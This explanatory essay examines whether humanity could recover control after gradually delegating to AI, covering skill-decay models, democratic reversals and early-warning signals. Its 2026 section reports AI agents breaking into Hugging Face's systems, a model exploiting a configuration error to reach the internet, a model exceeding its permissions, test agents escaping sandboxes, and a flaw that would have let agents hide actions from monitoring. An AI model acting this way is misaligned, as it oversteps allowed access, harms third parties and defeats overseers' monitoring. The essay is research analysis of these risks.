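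Their main test uses maths scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use standing in for delegation. The skill equation accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the 102 scores with only three adjustable constants. Separate straight lines for each country fit slightly better but need 30 constants. However, countries' scores differ from one another far more than they change over time, so a model that kept each country at its 2003 score would probably account for most of the variation too.

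The fall in scores may also have other causes. The average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018 and 472 in 2022, so 17 of the 28 points were lost in the period that includes the Covid-19 pandemic. Changes in curricula and populations may have contributed as well, and Park and colleagues accept that they can't establish the cause. Even if internet use did lower the scores, that would be little evidence of a threshold, because their model treats internet use as an outside input to the skill equation and omits the delegation equation. As in the case of the employer who fixes p, skill can then slide, but there is no tipping point.

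Another problem is that AI passed the supposed threshold some time ago. Park and colleagues estimate AI capability by dividing AI scores by expert scores on four tests, which cover general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. Their table puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 in April 2025. The simulated people ended up with almost no skill when AI capability was set at 0.95.

Nobody has observed a collapse of that kind, but this doesn't refute the model. Test scores can overstate how useful AI is at work, and the simulation shows where skill ends up, not how many years it takes to get there. At the rate estimated for pilots, losing half of a skill would take almost 30 years. A less generous reading of GPT-4's bar exam result would also lower the estimate of AI capability to 0.83, just under the threshold of 0.85, so the threshold is of little use as a warning level at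 present. Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis and say that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold.

#### Would it take centuries to recover?

Park and colleagues' equations don't support their further claim that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. At their standard settings, skill takes about 130 time units to fall from 0.5 to 0.01 under full delegation. If everyone then stopped using AI, skill would return to 0.5 in about 78 units, which matches the longest recovery time in their main text. The supplement gives about 2,000 units for recovery from zero, but the skill equation gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns.

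People stay in the low-skill state, then, because they keep delegating. The same is true in Huang and Vishnoi's model, where anyone with a trace of skill left would regain it if they stopped using AI for good. In both models, though, delegation follows automatically from results or from what other people do, and nobody can decide to stop. Whether a society could decide to stop depends on votes, leverage and organisation, which neither model includes.

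### From skill to control

These models apply to human control as a whole only if people can't act together to limit delegation. That may become true, but it is the point in dispute, so the models can't be evidence for it.

One would also have to assume that people tip together. If 1,000 professions each have their own tipping point, then as AI improves, translators may reach theirs first, radiologists four years later and judges 20 years after that. Average skill across the country would then fall smoothly. For the country as a whole to have a tipping point, each profession that tips must make others more likely to tip.

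*Cognitive Debt* (2026) treats society's ability to check AI output as a public good. A doctor who stops practising a skill loses some of it herself and also leaves fewer people able to catch errors or train the next generation. She has no reason to count that wider loss when she decides how much to delegate. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a similar model, in which a doctor who works through a hard diagnosis also adds a little to what all doctors know. An AI system can give the diagnosis without adding to that shared knowledge. As the shared knowledge shrinks, AI recommendations get worse too, since they draw on it. But knowledge collapses in that model only if people cut their own effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. Doctors might also rely less on AI as it gets worse, which would slow the decline.

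Finally, one would have to assume that control falls along with skill. Chin and colleagues describe humanity's control as the capacity to set and reset the goals that shape the future. Humanity has no central authority whose level of delegation could serve as p, and its resilience has come from having many parts that fail for different reasons. Control can also disappear while skills survive, for example if 30 excellent caseworkers cannot make the office use their skills. A model of control would need separate quantities for skill, leverage and the ability to coordinate, and would need to describe how each affects the others.

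### Thresholds that move

Sahoo models institutions rather than individuals. He defines the "reversibility threshold" as the point at which an institution can no longer justify the cost of rebuilding human judgement. The threshold depends on how fast AI improves, how deeply the institution has delegated, and where in the institution the losses fall.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an office's human capacity is at 80 per cent and falls by two points a year, and that rebuilding is worthwhile as long as capacity is above 20 per cent. The office has 30 years in which to start rebuilding. But if AI gets cheaper and the threshold rises by a point a year, capacity falls to the threshold after 20 years, at 40 per cent. A manager still using the old threshold would then think there were ten years left.

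Sahoo's mathematics adds less than his definition does. In his main equation, human capacity next year equals capacity this year minus losses from delegation and disuse. The equation has no term for rebuilding, so capacity can never rise, and any steady loss will eventually take it below any threshold. Sahoo reports that capacity reaches his threshold after 8 to 12 years with fast erosion, 15 to 20 with medium erosion and 40 to 50 with slow erosion, and he takes this as a sign that the threshold is robust. But capacity reaches it in all three cases because the equation leaves out recovery, and the equation doesn't show where the threshold should be.

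How fast conditions change can also determine whether a system tips. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) distinguishes two causes of tipping. A system may tip because outside conditions pass a critical level, at which its stable state disappears or becomes unstable. It may also tip, even where no critical level exists, because conditions change faster than some critical rate. The stable state then moves too fast for the system to keep up, and the system ends up outside the range of conditions from which it would return to that state.

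The person with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 20 per cent can tip in this way, depending on when AI improves. If AI skill jumps from 0.5 to 0.8 tomorrow, they lose their skill. If AI skill first stays at 0.5 for long enough, their own skill rises above 0.8 and they cut their delegation below 1/9. They then keep their skill when AI skill jumps to 0.8 and stays there.

For society, this suggests that slower AI progress might prevent a loss, not just delay it, if people use the time to build skills. The effect may not carry over to other models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) assumes that AI changes much faster than people do, and finds a tipping point under that assumption. It leaves open whether the tipping point would come later, or not at all, if both changed at similar speeds.

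Thresholds can also move in people's favour. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a penalty on delegation affects people's choices just as weaker AI would. If the penalty were 0.21, where the worst possible performance is a loss of 1, people would treat an AI system with a skill of 0.8 as if its skill were 0.5, and the saddle point would move back from 1/9 to 1/3.

But if AI becomes as good as the best people and nothing offsets its advantage, both skill models lose their threshold. The high-skill state is no longer stable, and everyone who delegates at all drifts towards full delegation, however skilled they were at the start. So in the situation that worries researchers most, these models predict a slide, and the tipping point is a level of AI capability rather than a level of human control.

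### One point of no return, several or none

This makes it harder to speak of a single point of no return. In the comments on Kokotajlo's essay on the website LessWrong, one reader objects that the term means nothing until one says what people could do about the problem, just as when it is too late to stop a falling ball depends on how strong a net one has. The reader adds that people lose influence continuously. For example, they lost some when OpenAI launched, and some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on the problem in 1960. On this view, a point of no return would be at best an approximation, and a sharp one would be surprising and would need an explanation.

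Kokotajlo largely agrees. He replies that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when most of that influence is gone. This answers the worry that the point may already have passed, but it also means that people in the slide at the start of this section never reach it. Those with 10 per cent of resources lose nine tenths of their share in about 12 years, then lose nine tenths of the remaining 1 per cent in about another 12. If the loss is always measured from the present, the point of no return is always about 12 years away.

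The objection is right about slides, and right that a threshold depends on what people can do. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the basin boundary is a point of no return for someone who always follows the results. Someone who can give up AI for a year has a later point of no return, and someone who can give it up permanently has none. Influence may also grow for a time. Another reader points out that people today are trying to shape outcomes they can't yet see, and that they will know more later.

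A decline can have a sharp threshold without any feedback loop. A council bloc that needs 34 votes for a veto, for example, loses it the day it falls to 33. A self-reinforcing decline in human control would have a single tipping point only if three conditions held. Below some level of control, each loss would have to cause further losses faster than people could repair them, while above that level repair would have to outpace loss. The losses would also have to spread from one area of life to the next, or the areas would tip separately. And the threshold would have to move slowly compared with the decline, or no single level would mark the tipping point. Nobody has shown that human control meets these conditions.

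If the areas tip separately, medicine, the courts and the armed forces could each have their own threshold. These might be easier to study than a single threshold for everything, but researchers haven't got far. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone.

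Different degrees of recovery could also have different thresholds. In the strike example, people need 5 per cent of essential output to win small concessions and 20 per cent to regain full control. If their share followed the slide from 90 per cent, it would fall below 20 per cent after about 18 years and below 5 per cent after about 26. In the eight years between, strikers at the benefits office might do better to ask for the training of new caseworkers than for a right of appeal, since an office that could manage without its AI system would have less reason to hold out when the strikers returned with the larger demand.

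## Have groups that lost control ever won it back?

Many people have lost control of their country's affairs to a ruler, a party or an invader, and some of them got it back. No country has yet lost control to AI. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) counted how often countries that became less democratic between 1900 and 2022 recovered.

### How often declines in democracy reverse

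The count relies on an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. It comes from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that asks experts to rate each country. A decline starts when a country loses at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts if the total loss reaches 0.10. It ends when the score clearly turns upwards or has hardly moved for five years. If a recovery of at least 0.10 starts within five years of the end of the decline, Nord and colleagues treat the decline and recovery as one episode. Later V-Dem publications call this a U-turn.

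Of 204 completed declines, 98 (48 per cent) reversed in this way. Another 40 were still going on in 2022, and if none of those reverse, the share falls to 40 per cent. In later slides, Nord gives 102 reversals out of 198 declines up to 2023 (52 per cent). In 68 of the original 98 reversals, the country ended up within 0.10 of its old score, while in 23 it ended higher and in seven lower.

How far these countries fell matters most for the question of a threshold. In 93 of the 98 episodes, the country was an autocracy at its lowest point, and in 67 it was a closed autocracy, where citizens can't choose between parties. So people have often recovered from having almost no formal control over their government.

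However, the five-year rule excludes slow recoveries from the 48 per cent. Argentina's last military dictatorship ended with free elections in 1983, but it doesn't count as a reversal because the recovery began six years after the decline ended. The average episode lasts nine years from the first loss to the last gain, but this average leaves out the same slow cases, so it doesn't show how long recovery takes in general. The standard for a full recovery is also generous, since a country that lost 0.19 and regained only 0.10 would meet it.

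Some countries also had help that a society under AI control couldn't expect. Many of the reversals in the 1940s happened because Allied armies drove out German occupiers. If AI systems had taken over in most countries, there might be no outside army to help.

In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) point out that 36 of the 68 countries that returned to their old score were not democracies before the decline either. They also found that about four in five countries that returned to democracy before 1994 kept their new level for at least five years, compared with about one in ten of those that have returned since. The later figure may be too low if it includes countries that recovered less than five years ago, but the two recent recoveries that lasted five years, in Mali and Malawi, both failed in the sixth.

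Slow losses may also be harder to undo than fast ones. In the seven episodes that left a country clearly worse off, the decline had taken 5.6 years on average, compared with 2.9 years across all 98 episodes. Nord and colleagues suggest this is because a country can reopen its parliament and courts after a short military coup while the people who worked there still know what to do. That knowledge is lost if a government takes institutions apart over many years. Seven cases are too few to prove much, but gradual disempowerment would be a slow loss of this kind.

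### Five groups that lost control

Nord and Lindberg (2025) note that successful reversals often combined mass protest, a united opposition that worked with judges and civil society, and pressure from abroad. This suggests that people who recovered control had something to bargain with and someone powerful on their side. The table compares five groups on both.

| Group | Formal share at its lowest | Leverage that remained | Allies among the powerful | Time to recover |
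|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in New Jersey, from 1807 | No votes | Work, and later women's votes in other states | Male politicians and voters, often relatives | 113 years |
| Black South Africans, from 1936 | No votes for parliament | Labour in mines and factories | Some white business leaders, foreign banks and governments | 58 years |
| Hungary's opposition, from 2010 | Less than a third of the seats | Votes | The EU, and defectors from the ruling party | 16 years |
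| British aristocracy, from 1911 | Power to delay laws, later 92 reserved seats | Wealth, but little that others needed | Many Conservatives, at first | No recovery |
| Aboriginal Australians, from 1788 | No federal vote for most people until 1962 | Labour on some cattle stations | Trade unions, later some governments and judges | Partial after almost two centuries |

#### Women in New Jersey

Women in New Jersey won back the vote after losing it, whereas women in most places were gaining it for the first time. The state's 1776 constitution let all inhabitants with enough property vote, including widows and unmarried women. In 1807 the legislature restricted the vote to white men. Women regained it in 1920 through the Nineteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, although many Black women in the South could not use it until the 1960s.

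The House of Representatives passed the amendment in 1919 by 304 votes to 89, all cast by men. Tennessee, the last state needed, ratified it after a legislator, Harry Burn, changed sides. He was carrying a letter from his mother asking him to support it. In the terms used earlier, this was recovery by permission, but women had ways to obtain that permission. By 1919 they had full voting rights in 15 states, so many members of Congress already needed their support, and they lived with the men who were deciding.

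#### Black South Africans

In South Africa's Cape province, Black men who met property and education requirements could vote alongside white men until 1936. Parliament then moved them to a separate voter list that elected a few white representatives, and abolished those seats in 1960. Black South Africans, who were about three quarters of the population, had no say in electing the government.

White South Africans' mines, factories and homes depended on Black workers. In 1985, as strikes and unrest spread and foreign banks refused to renew loans, the chairman of the mining company Anglo American led a group of executives to Zambia to meet exiled leaders of the African National Congress. Two years later, although it was already looking for a political settlement, the company broke a strike by dismissing tens of thousands of miners. In 1992 nearly 69 per cent of white voters backed negotiations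 to end white rule, and in 1994 Black South Africans voted in a national election for the first time.

Historians still argue about how much strikes, sanctions and the end of the Cold War each contributed to the end of apartheid in South Africa. Black workers' labour probably wouldn't have given them enough leverage on its own, since the country had depended on it throughout apartheid.

#### Hungary's opposition

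Opponents of Viktor Orbán's Hungarian party, Fidesz, never lost the right to vote, but in 2010 they lost the third of parliamentary seats they needed to block constitutional changes. Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to write a new constitution, redesign the electoral system and put its supporters in charge of courts and public media. It won two thirds of the seats again in each of the next three elections.

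From 2021 the EU withheld billions in funding from Hungary over corruption and attacks on democratic institutions. Orbán's opponent, Péter Magyar, came from Fidesz and broke with it in 2024. On 12 April 2026 his party, Tisza, won 141 of parliament's 199 seats and Fidesz won 52, according to ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky*.

Changing Orbán's constitution takes 133 votes. If Tisza had won nine fewer seats, Magyar could still have governed, but he would have needed other parties' votes to change it. Fidesz appointees could have obstructed his laws for years. This happened in Poland after a similar change of government in 2023. Bianchi and colleagues describe how the president's veto and the constitutional court held up reforms there.

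Tisza quickly used its 141 seats to amend the constitution. In June, Parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including years already served, which bars Orbán from returning to the post. Observador's *Parlamento húngaro aprova revisão constitucional que limita mandados do primeiro-ministro* (2026) gives the vote as 135 to 50, two votes more than the minimum. In July, Parliament voted 139 to 6 to remove the president while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to KIRO 7's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Hungary’s Magyar vows accountability for Orbán era while holding firm on migration* (2026) reports that the EU had meanwhile agreed to release about $18.4 billion.

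Fidesz calls the changes an attack on democracy. Magyar is using the same two-thirds majority that Orbán used, and another party with that many seats could reverse his work just as quickly. By the five-year standard of Bianchi and colleagues, Hungary's recovery can't count as lasting until 2031 at the earliest.

#### The British aristocracy

In 1909 the House of Lords, made up almost entirely of hereditary peers, could still veto any law. That year it rejected a budget that taxed land. In November 1910 the King secretly promised to appoint hundreds of new peers if the government won another election and the Lords kept resisting. The government stayed in power after the December election, and in 1911 the Lords voted by 131 to 114 to give up their veto over most laws, which they could then only delay. In 1999 Parliament removed all but 92 of the hereditary peers.

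Their economic position had weakened long before that. From the 1870s, cheap American grain pushed down farm rents, and Britain depended less on what their estates produced. Many families stayed rich and some still are, so their position resembles relative disempowerment. They had half of Parliament when the decline became serious, but they never regained their former power.

The Lords' loss of power is a poor example of a whole population failing to recover control, because hardly anyone else seems to have wanted them to regain it. A few thousand families had ruled over millions of people, who gained when the Lords lost power. The case does show that a large formal share of power can disappear quickly when its holders have little that others need.

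#### Aboriginal Australians

British settlers in Australia mainly wanted land, whereas those in South Africa also came to rely on local people's labour. Disease, killings and loss of land sharply reduced Australia's Aboriginal population while settlers kept arriving. Indigenous people made up the country's whole population before 1788 and are now about 4 per cent of it.

Aboriginal Australians had more success where settlers needed their work. In 1966 about 200 Gurindji cattle workers and their families walked off Wave Hill station in the Northern Territory and demanded their land. Trade unions supported them, and in 1975 the government handed over part of it. Aboriginal workers elsewhere lost this leverage. When cattle owners had to pay them equal wages from 1968, many owners dismissed them and used fences and helicopters to do some of the work.

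Australia's Parliament extended the federal vote to all Aboriginal adults in 1962, and since 1992 courts have recognised their rights over large areas of land. They haven't regained control of the country, and at 4 per cent of voters, they are too few to do so through elections. In 2023 about 60 per cent of voters rejected a proposal to give Indigenous people an advisory body to Parliament.

### What the cases have in common

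The formal share of power a group held at its lowest point is a poor predictor of whether it recovered. Black South Africans and the women of New Jersey had no votes and won them back, while the British aristocracy still had a full veto in 1909, then lost it and never recovered it. So a low formal share doesn't by itself make a loss of control irreversible, at least when one group of people rules another.

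Leverage and allies fit the five cases better, but it is hard to tell which mattered more. The South African executives talked to the African National Congress partly because they needed Black workers, so leverage helped create allies. In the American case, personal ties and votes in other states probably mattered more than the threat of a strike. Hungary's opposition had the EU's support for years but still had to win an election.

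Another explanation is that the groups that won back control were larger. Women were about half of New Jersey's population, Black South Africans were a large majority, and Magyar's voters gave him a two-thirds majority in Parliament. The groups that failed or only partly recovered were small minorities by the end. But a majority helps only if someone counts its votes or needs its cooperation, and Black South Africans were a majority throughout the decades in which they had no vote. Eight billion people facing a few companies' AI systems therefore couldn't rely on their numbers alone.

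These are also five hand-picked cases, and a different five might support a different conclusion. Such comparisons rarely include peoples who lost so badly that nobody was left to attempt a recovery, which makes recovery look more common than it was.

### Could AI remove both leverage and allies?

AI may be different because the groups that regained control still had ways to influence those in power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that past regimes depended on people. South African business executives flew to Zambia in 1985 to meet the ANC, but they would have had less reason to go if AI systems could have run the country's mines. Family ties also gave people influence. Harry Burn voted for women's suffrage in the Tennessee legislature in 1920 after his mother wrote to him urging him to support it, and AI systems have no relatives who could sway them in this way.

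This argument is stronger for leverage than for allies. As long as people own the AI systems, some people with power still have relatives, friends and perhaps a conscience. Owners may also fall out with each other and look for public support, as Magyar did after he left Fidesz. AI systems might also be allies if developers managed to build them to protect people's ability to take back control. But people couldn't rely on that in the most worrying case, where the systems or their owners want to prevent a recovery.

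Sceptics can reply that past elites also looked impossible to remove. Hungary's Fidesz party had won four elections in a row and had designed the electoral system in its own favour. In the 1980s South Africa's government had the strongest army in the region. Anyone who had said that control could never be won back in either country would have been wrong, and people who now say the same about a future loss of control to AI may be making a similar mistake.

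This reply has some merit because it shows how badly people can judge whether a loss is permanent, but its examples are all elites that fell. The Australian settlers' hold on the continent also looked unassailable, and it has lasted. The elites that fell needed the people they excluded, or at least still let them vote. The argument about AI is that elites could stop doing either, and these defeats don't show that an elite without such needs would fall too.

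The Wave Hill strike and the dismissals that followed elsewhere are probably the closest small-scale comparison. Aboriginal workers had leverage while station owners needed them, and much less once the owners could replace them. But some of their strongest gains came later, from courts and parliaments where other Australians took their side. People who had lost their leverage to AI might also recover something through allies, but they could not force anyone to grant it.

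Time may also matter more than it did in the past. Women in New Jersey waited 113 years to regain the vote, and by then the men who had taken it away had died and others had replaced them. An AI system need not retire, and its owners could copy it. But developers replace their models far more often than countries replace their governments, and if people still control that process, each replacement is a chance to change what the system does.

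### What developers managed to stop in 2026

AI companies had several occasions in 2026 to show whether they could stop their own work. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

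Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the pause substantially delayed research, though OpenAI said that it "did not halt all research". The article also reports that new monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it covers. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

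Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

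The same month, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models again. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its secured systems. Some escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed.

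Outsiders could check only part of OpenAI's security overhaul. On 22 October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said that an earlier review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

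These episodes are good evidence that, in 2026, people at the leading companies could still notice a problem, decide to stop and enforce that decision, even when it cost them money. This is part of their ability to recover control, and it may weaken if they leave it to AI to notice problems. OpenAI's monitoring already passes suspicious activity to automated investigators, and the company expects AI models to do most security work soon.

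Stopping training is also easier than withdrawing a system that people rely on. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, no benefits office was using it yet, so none had to find caseworkers to replace it. The pauses are more like postponing an upgrade than like the recoveries in South Africa or Hungary, and the companies still owned the systems they were restraining.

It is even harder for companies to stop together. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match this. The evaluators would give outsiders a better view of what the companies do, but a company can accept them without slowing down. Meta's chief executive,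 Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

The companies also decided when to stop and when to start again without involving voters or the people whose work the models might replace. A company can withstand an 11-day pause even if its rivals carry on. In a year-long pause it would probably lose customers and researchers, so it would have much more reason to wait until its rivals agreed to pause too.

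## Could the threshold be detected before it is crossed?

OpenAI stopped its training runs and so learned that it still could. Testing a whole society's control over AI in the same way would be very disruptive, so it would help to have a sign that the capacity to recover control was running low while there was still enough of it to use. Ecologists have looked for such signs because lakes and fish stocks can also seem healthy for years and then deteriorate suddenly.

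### Slower recovery as a warning sign

The best-known candidate for a warning sign is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small shocks as it gets closer to certain kinds of tipping point. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes this effect. In the paper's simplest model, the speed of recovery is proportional to the distance between the stable state and the point past which the system no longer returns to it.

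Suppose the team of 30 caseworkers, which grows back if ten leave but disappears if 20 do, has its basin boundary at 15. The gap between its stable size and the boundary is 15, and the team takes four months to recover from a resignation. The office then delegates more claims, the stable size falls to 27, and the boundary rises to 22. The gap is now five, and recovering from a resignation takes a year, three times as long as before, although the team has shrunk by only a tenth.

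Nobody has to cause any shocks to measure this, because resignations, flu and sudden rushes of claims happen anyway and leave traces in the office's figures. Let yₙ be the difference between the backlog of claims in week n and its usual level. In the simplest case, each value is a fraction a of the last one plus noise:

yₙ₊₁ = ayₙ + σεₙ

Here εₙ is a new random number each week, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and σ sets the size of the shocks. If a is 0.5, an extra 80 claims shrink to 40 after a week and 20 after two. If a is 0.9, 72 are left after a week and about 65 after two. The excess then takes between six and seven weeks to halve.

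The fraction a is also the autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between one week's value and the next. It determines the variance V too. The new noise has nothing to do with the old value, so a steady variance must satisfy V = a²V + σ², which gives

V = σ²/(1 − a²).

When a is 0.5, the variance V is 1.33σ², and when a is 0.9, it is 5.26σ². The same shocks therefore produce about 3.9 times as much variance, and typical swings in the backlog are about twice as large. The variance grows without limit as a approaches 1. Someone who knew nothing about the caseworkers could see both the autocorrelation and the variance rise by watching the backlog.

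Warning signals have worked in at least one large experiment. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes how researchers added predatory fish to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

Even when the signals work, they don't locate the threshold. Scheffer and colleagues say that most of them can be interpreted only by comparing them with earlier values, and that a shock will often tip a system well before it reaches the critical point. Weaker versions of the same signals can also come before changes that are easy to reverse.

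### When there is no warning

Critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from disturbances, occurs before only one kind of threshold, and human control may depend on other kinds. If a council bloc needs 34 votes for a veto, it can shrink from 40 members to 34 without any such slowing, then lose the veto when one more member leaves. A general strike that works only if the strikers produce at least 5 per cent of essential output could fail in the same way as their share falls. If human control declines gradually instead, there is no tipping point to detect.

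A system with a tipping point may still cross it without warning. If 20 of the 30 caseworkers resign in one week over pay, the team disappears even if it was recovering quickly the week before. Conditions can also change too fast for the usual signals, which come from data collected while conditions drift slowly. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) calls this "demanding in practice", and AI has not been changing slowly. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the person who loses their skill when AI skill jumps from 0.5 to 0.8 would show nothing unusual the day before the jump.

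Short data series also make detection difficult. *Trajectory-Aware Reliability Modeling of Democratic Systems* (2026) uses V-Dem data on 139 countries, with about 35 yearly observations for each. Suppose one country's true autocorrelation rises from 0.5 in the first half of the series to 0.7 in the second. With 17 years in each half, the standard error of the difference is about 0.27 by the usual approximation, which is larger than the 0.2 rise. An alternative is to compare many connected places with one another instead of following one place for a long time. A country with hundreds of benefits offices might allow that, although parts of a real network can be in quite different states even when no transition is near.

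Finally, the shocks may change. A recession could double the swings in the backlog even if the caseworkers were as capable as ever. Or AI could absorb sudden rushes of claims, making the backlog steadier as the last caseworkers left. *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere* reports a similar effect in models of ecosystems, where adding human behaviour can mute the usual signals, though in many of these models data on the people predict the change better than data on the environment.

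### Studying only the collapses

Researchers often test these signals on historical collapses, which can make the signals look better than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this mistake to one made in criminal trials. In a city of millions, several innocent people may match a witness's description, even if each had only a tiny chance of matching it. A prosecutor commits the fallacy by concluding from that tiny chance that a defendant who matches is almost certainly guilty.

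In one simulation study, animal populations died out if they fell below a certain size. Conditions stayed constant, so nothing was pushing any population towards a tipping point, but 266 of them still collapsed by chance. Before collapsing, many of these showed a stronger rise in variance and autocorrelation than populations in general. Chance collapses usually happen through a quick run of bad luck, which looks a lot like slow recovery in the data.

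Boettiger and Hastings count these as false alarms, even though the populations did collapse, because each population was still likely to return to normal at the time of the forecast. A more specific test, which fits a model of a system approaching a tipping point, raised no false alarms in the 266 cases, but they don't claim that it can't make this error. Experiments with many copies of the same system avoid this error because researchers can also count the copies that didn't collapse. In a follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they accept that collapses due purely to chance may never be detectable in advance.

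Finding rising variance in ten institutions that ended up delegating everything to AI would mean little without the same figures for institutions that didn't.

### Tests on societies

Tests on human societies are rare. The most encouraging is *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021), which uses tree rings to count the trees people felled for construction each year between about AD 500 and 1300, as a rough sign of their confidence in the existing order. Archaeologists divide the history of these societies, in the US Southwest, into periods that each ended in a transformation, when people abandoned their settlements and ways of building. Autocorrelation in the tree counts rose in the decades before four of the five transformations, and the probability of such a set of rises occurring by chance was about 0.4 per cent.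 The exception was the last transformation, when the remaining farmers left the area during a severe climatic downturn.

This is better evidence than a single collapse would be, but the selection error may still apply, because every period in the study ended in a transformation and the random series used for comparison did not have to. The result also came roughly seven centuries after the events. A Pueblo farmer at the time would have seen only that people built a lot in some years and little in others.

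*The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) is more discouraging. It combined autocorrelation and variance in small investors' share orders into a warning score, and tested whether the score could predict 163 reversals in how prices responded to large institutions' trades over 1,259 trading days. The warning score's performance was between 0.504 and 0.560 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The paper's suggested explanation is that investors start to copy one another too suddenly for the signals to build up. A rush to delegate to AI after a competitor does so might also be too sudden to give warning.

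Political change may also come in jumps. In V-Dem data from 1900 to 2021, Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes*, find that countries tend to change little for a time, sometimes for decades, and then change a great deal in a year. A model in which both the waiting times and the jumps are random closely reproduces the overall pattern for 108 countries between 1990 and 2020. Uhlig and colleagues don't test warning signals, but in a random walk like theirs, a country's small movements don't help predict when the next big one will come. Real countries may still give warnings, because a model can match the overall pattern and miss them.

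In *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics*, Jochim and Bornholdt (2026) found an early warning that one dominant idea is about to replace another, but only in a simulation. The signal is the effective number of opinion groups, 1/Σp², where p is each group's share of the population. Two equal groups count as 2, while a 90 to 10 split counts as about 1.2. Their historical data are counts of wars, riots and other disturbances, which cluster in time in China and the United States but weakly or not at all in the sparser European records. These counts can't show whether opinions fragmented beforehand.

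Better data may not be enough to detect the threshold in advance. A beehive is much easier to monitor than a country, yet *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the method gave beekeepers no useful warning of a colony's collapse. Human control also has no agreed measure comparable to hive temperature.

### How often people overrule the AI

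A more direct approach is to measure what people still decide and what they could do without AI. Moon and Boudreaux say there are no widely accepted metrics for this. In RAND's interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the AI handles.

The override rate is the easiest of these measures to collect, since any office that logs both the recommendation and the final decision can calculate it. But it can fall for opposite reasons, as this invented example shows.

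| For every 1,000 claims | AI errors | Share officials catch | Overrides | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Later, if the AI has improved | 40 | 80% | 32 | 8 |
| Later, if officials have stopped checking | 100 | 32% | 32 | 68 |

Overrides fall from 80 to 32 in both cases. The office could tell the cases apart by slipping claims with known errors into the officials' work and counting how many they catch. Airport security services do this when they project pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of ordinary bags.

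A target for overrides would make matters worse. If the council required at least 50 per 1,000 claims, officials could comply by reversing some correct decisions. The override rate also leaves out everything that happens before the recommendation, such as which options the AI system lists. Some organisations probably record these figures for internal use, but there seems to be no comparable series for a whole country.

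Decision time is also an ambiguous measure. Sahoo proposes tracking the ratio of human to AI decision time, and expects human capacity to erode as the ratio rises. But the ratio rises whenever AI gets faster, even if people decide as well and as quickly as before. It would be more useful to measure how many minutes officials spend on each claim, and whether they find more of the planted errors when they have more time.

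### What happens when the system goes down

An AI outage tests whether people can manage without the system, and one simple measure is how long an office takes to return to normal. Systems near a tipping point often recover more slowly from disturbances, a pattern called critical slowing down. By analogy, longer recoveries from outages would suggest that the threshold is getting closer.

Recovery time can easily improve while people lose the ability to decide claims themselves. Suppose the system is down for a day and 400 claims pile up. In the first year, caseworkers decide 160 by hand during the outage and spend the next two days helping to clear the rest. Five years later, nobody can decide any by hand, but a much faster system clears all 400 within an hour of coming back. The office should therefore record how many claims people decide correctly while the system is down.

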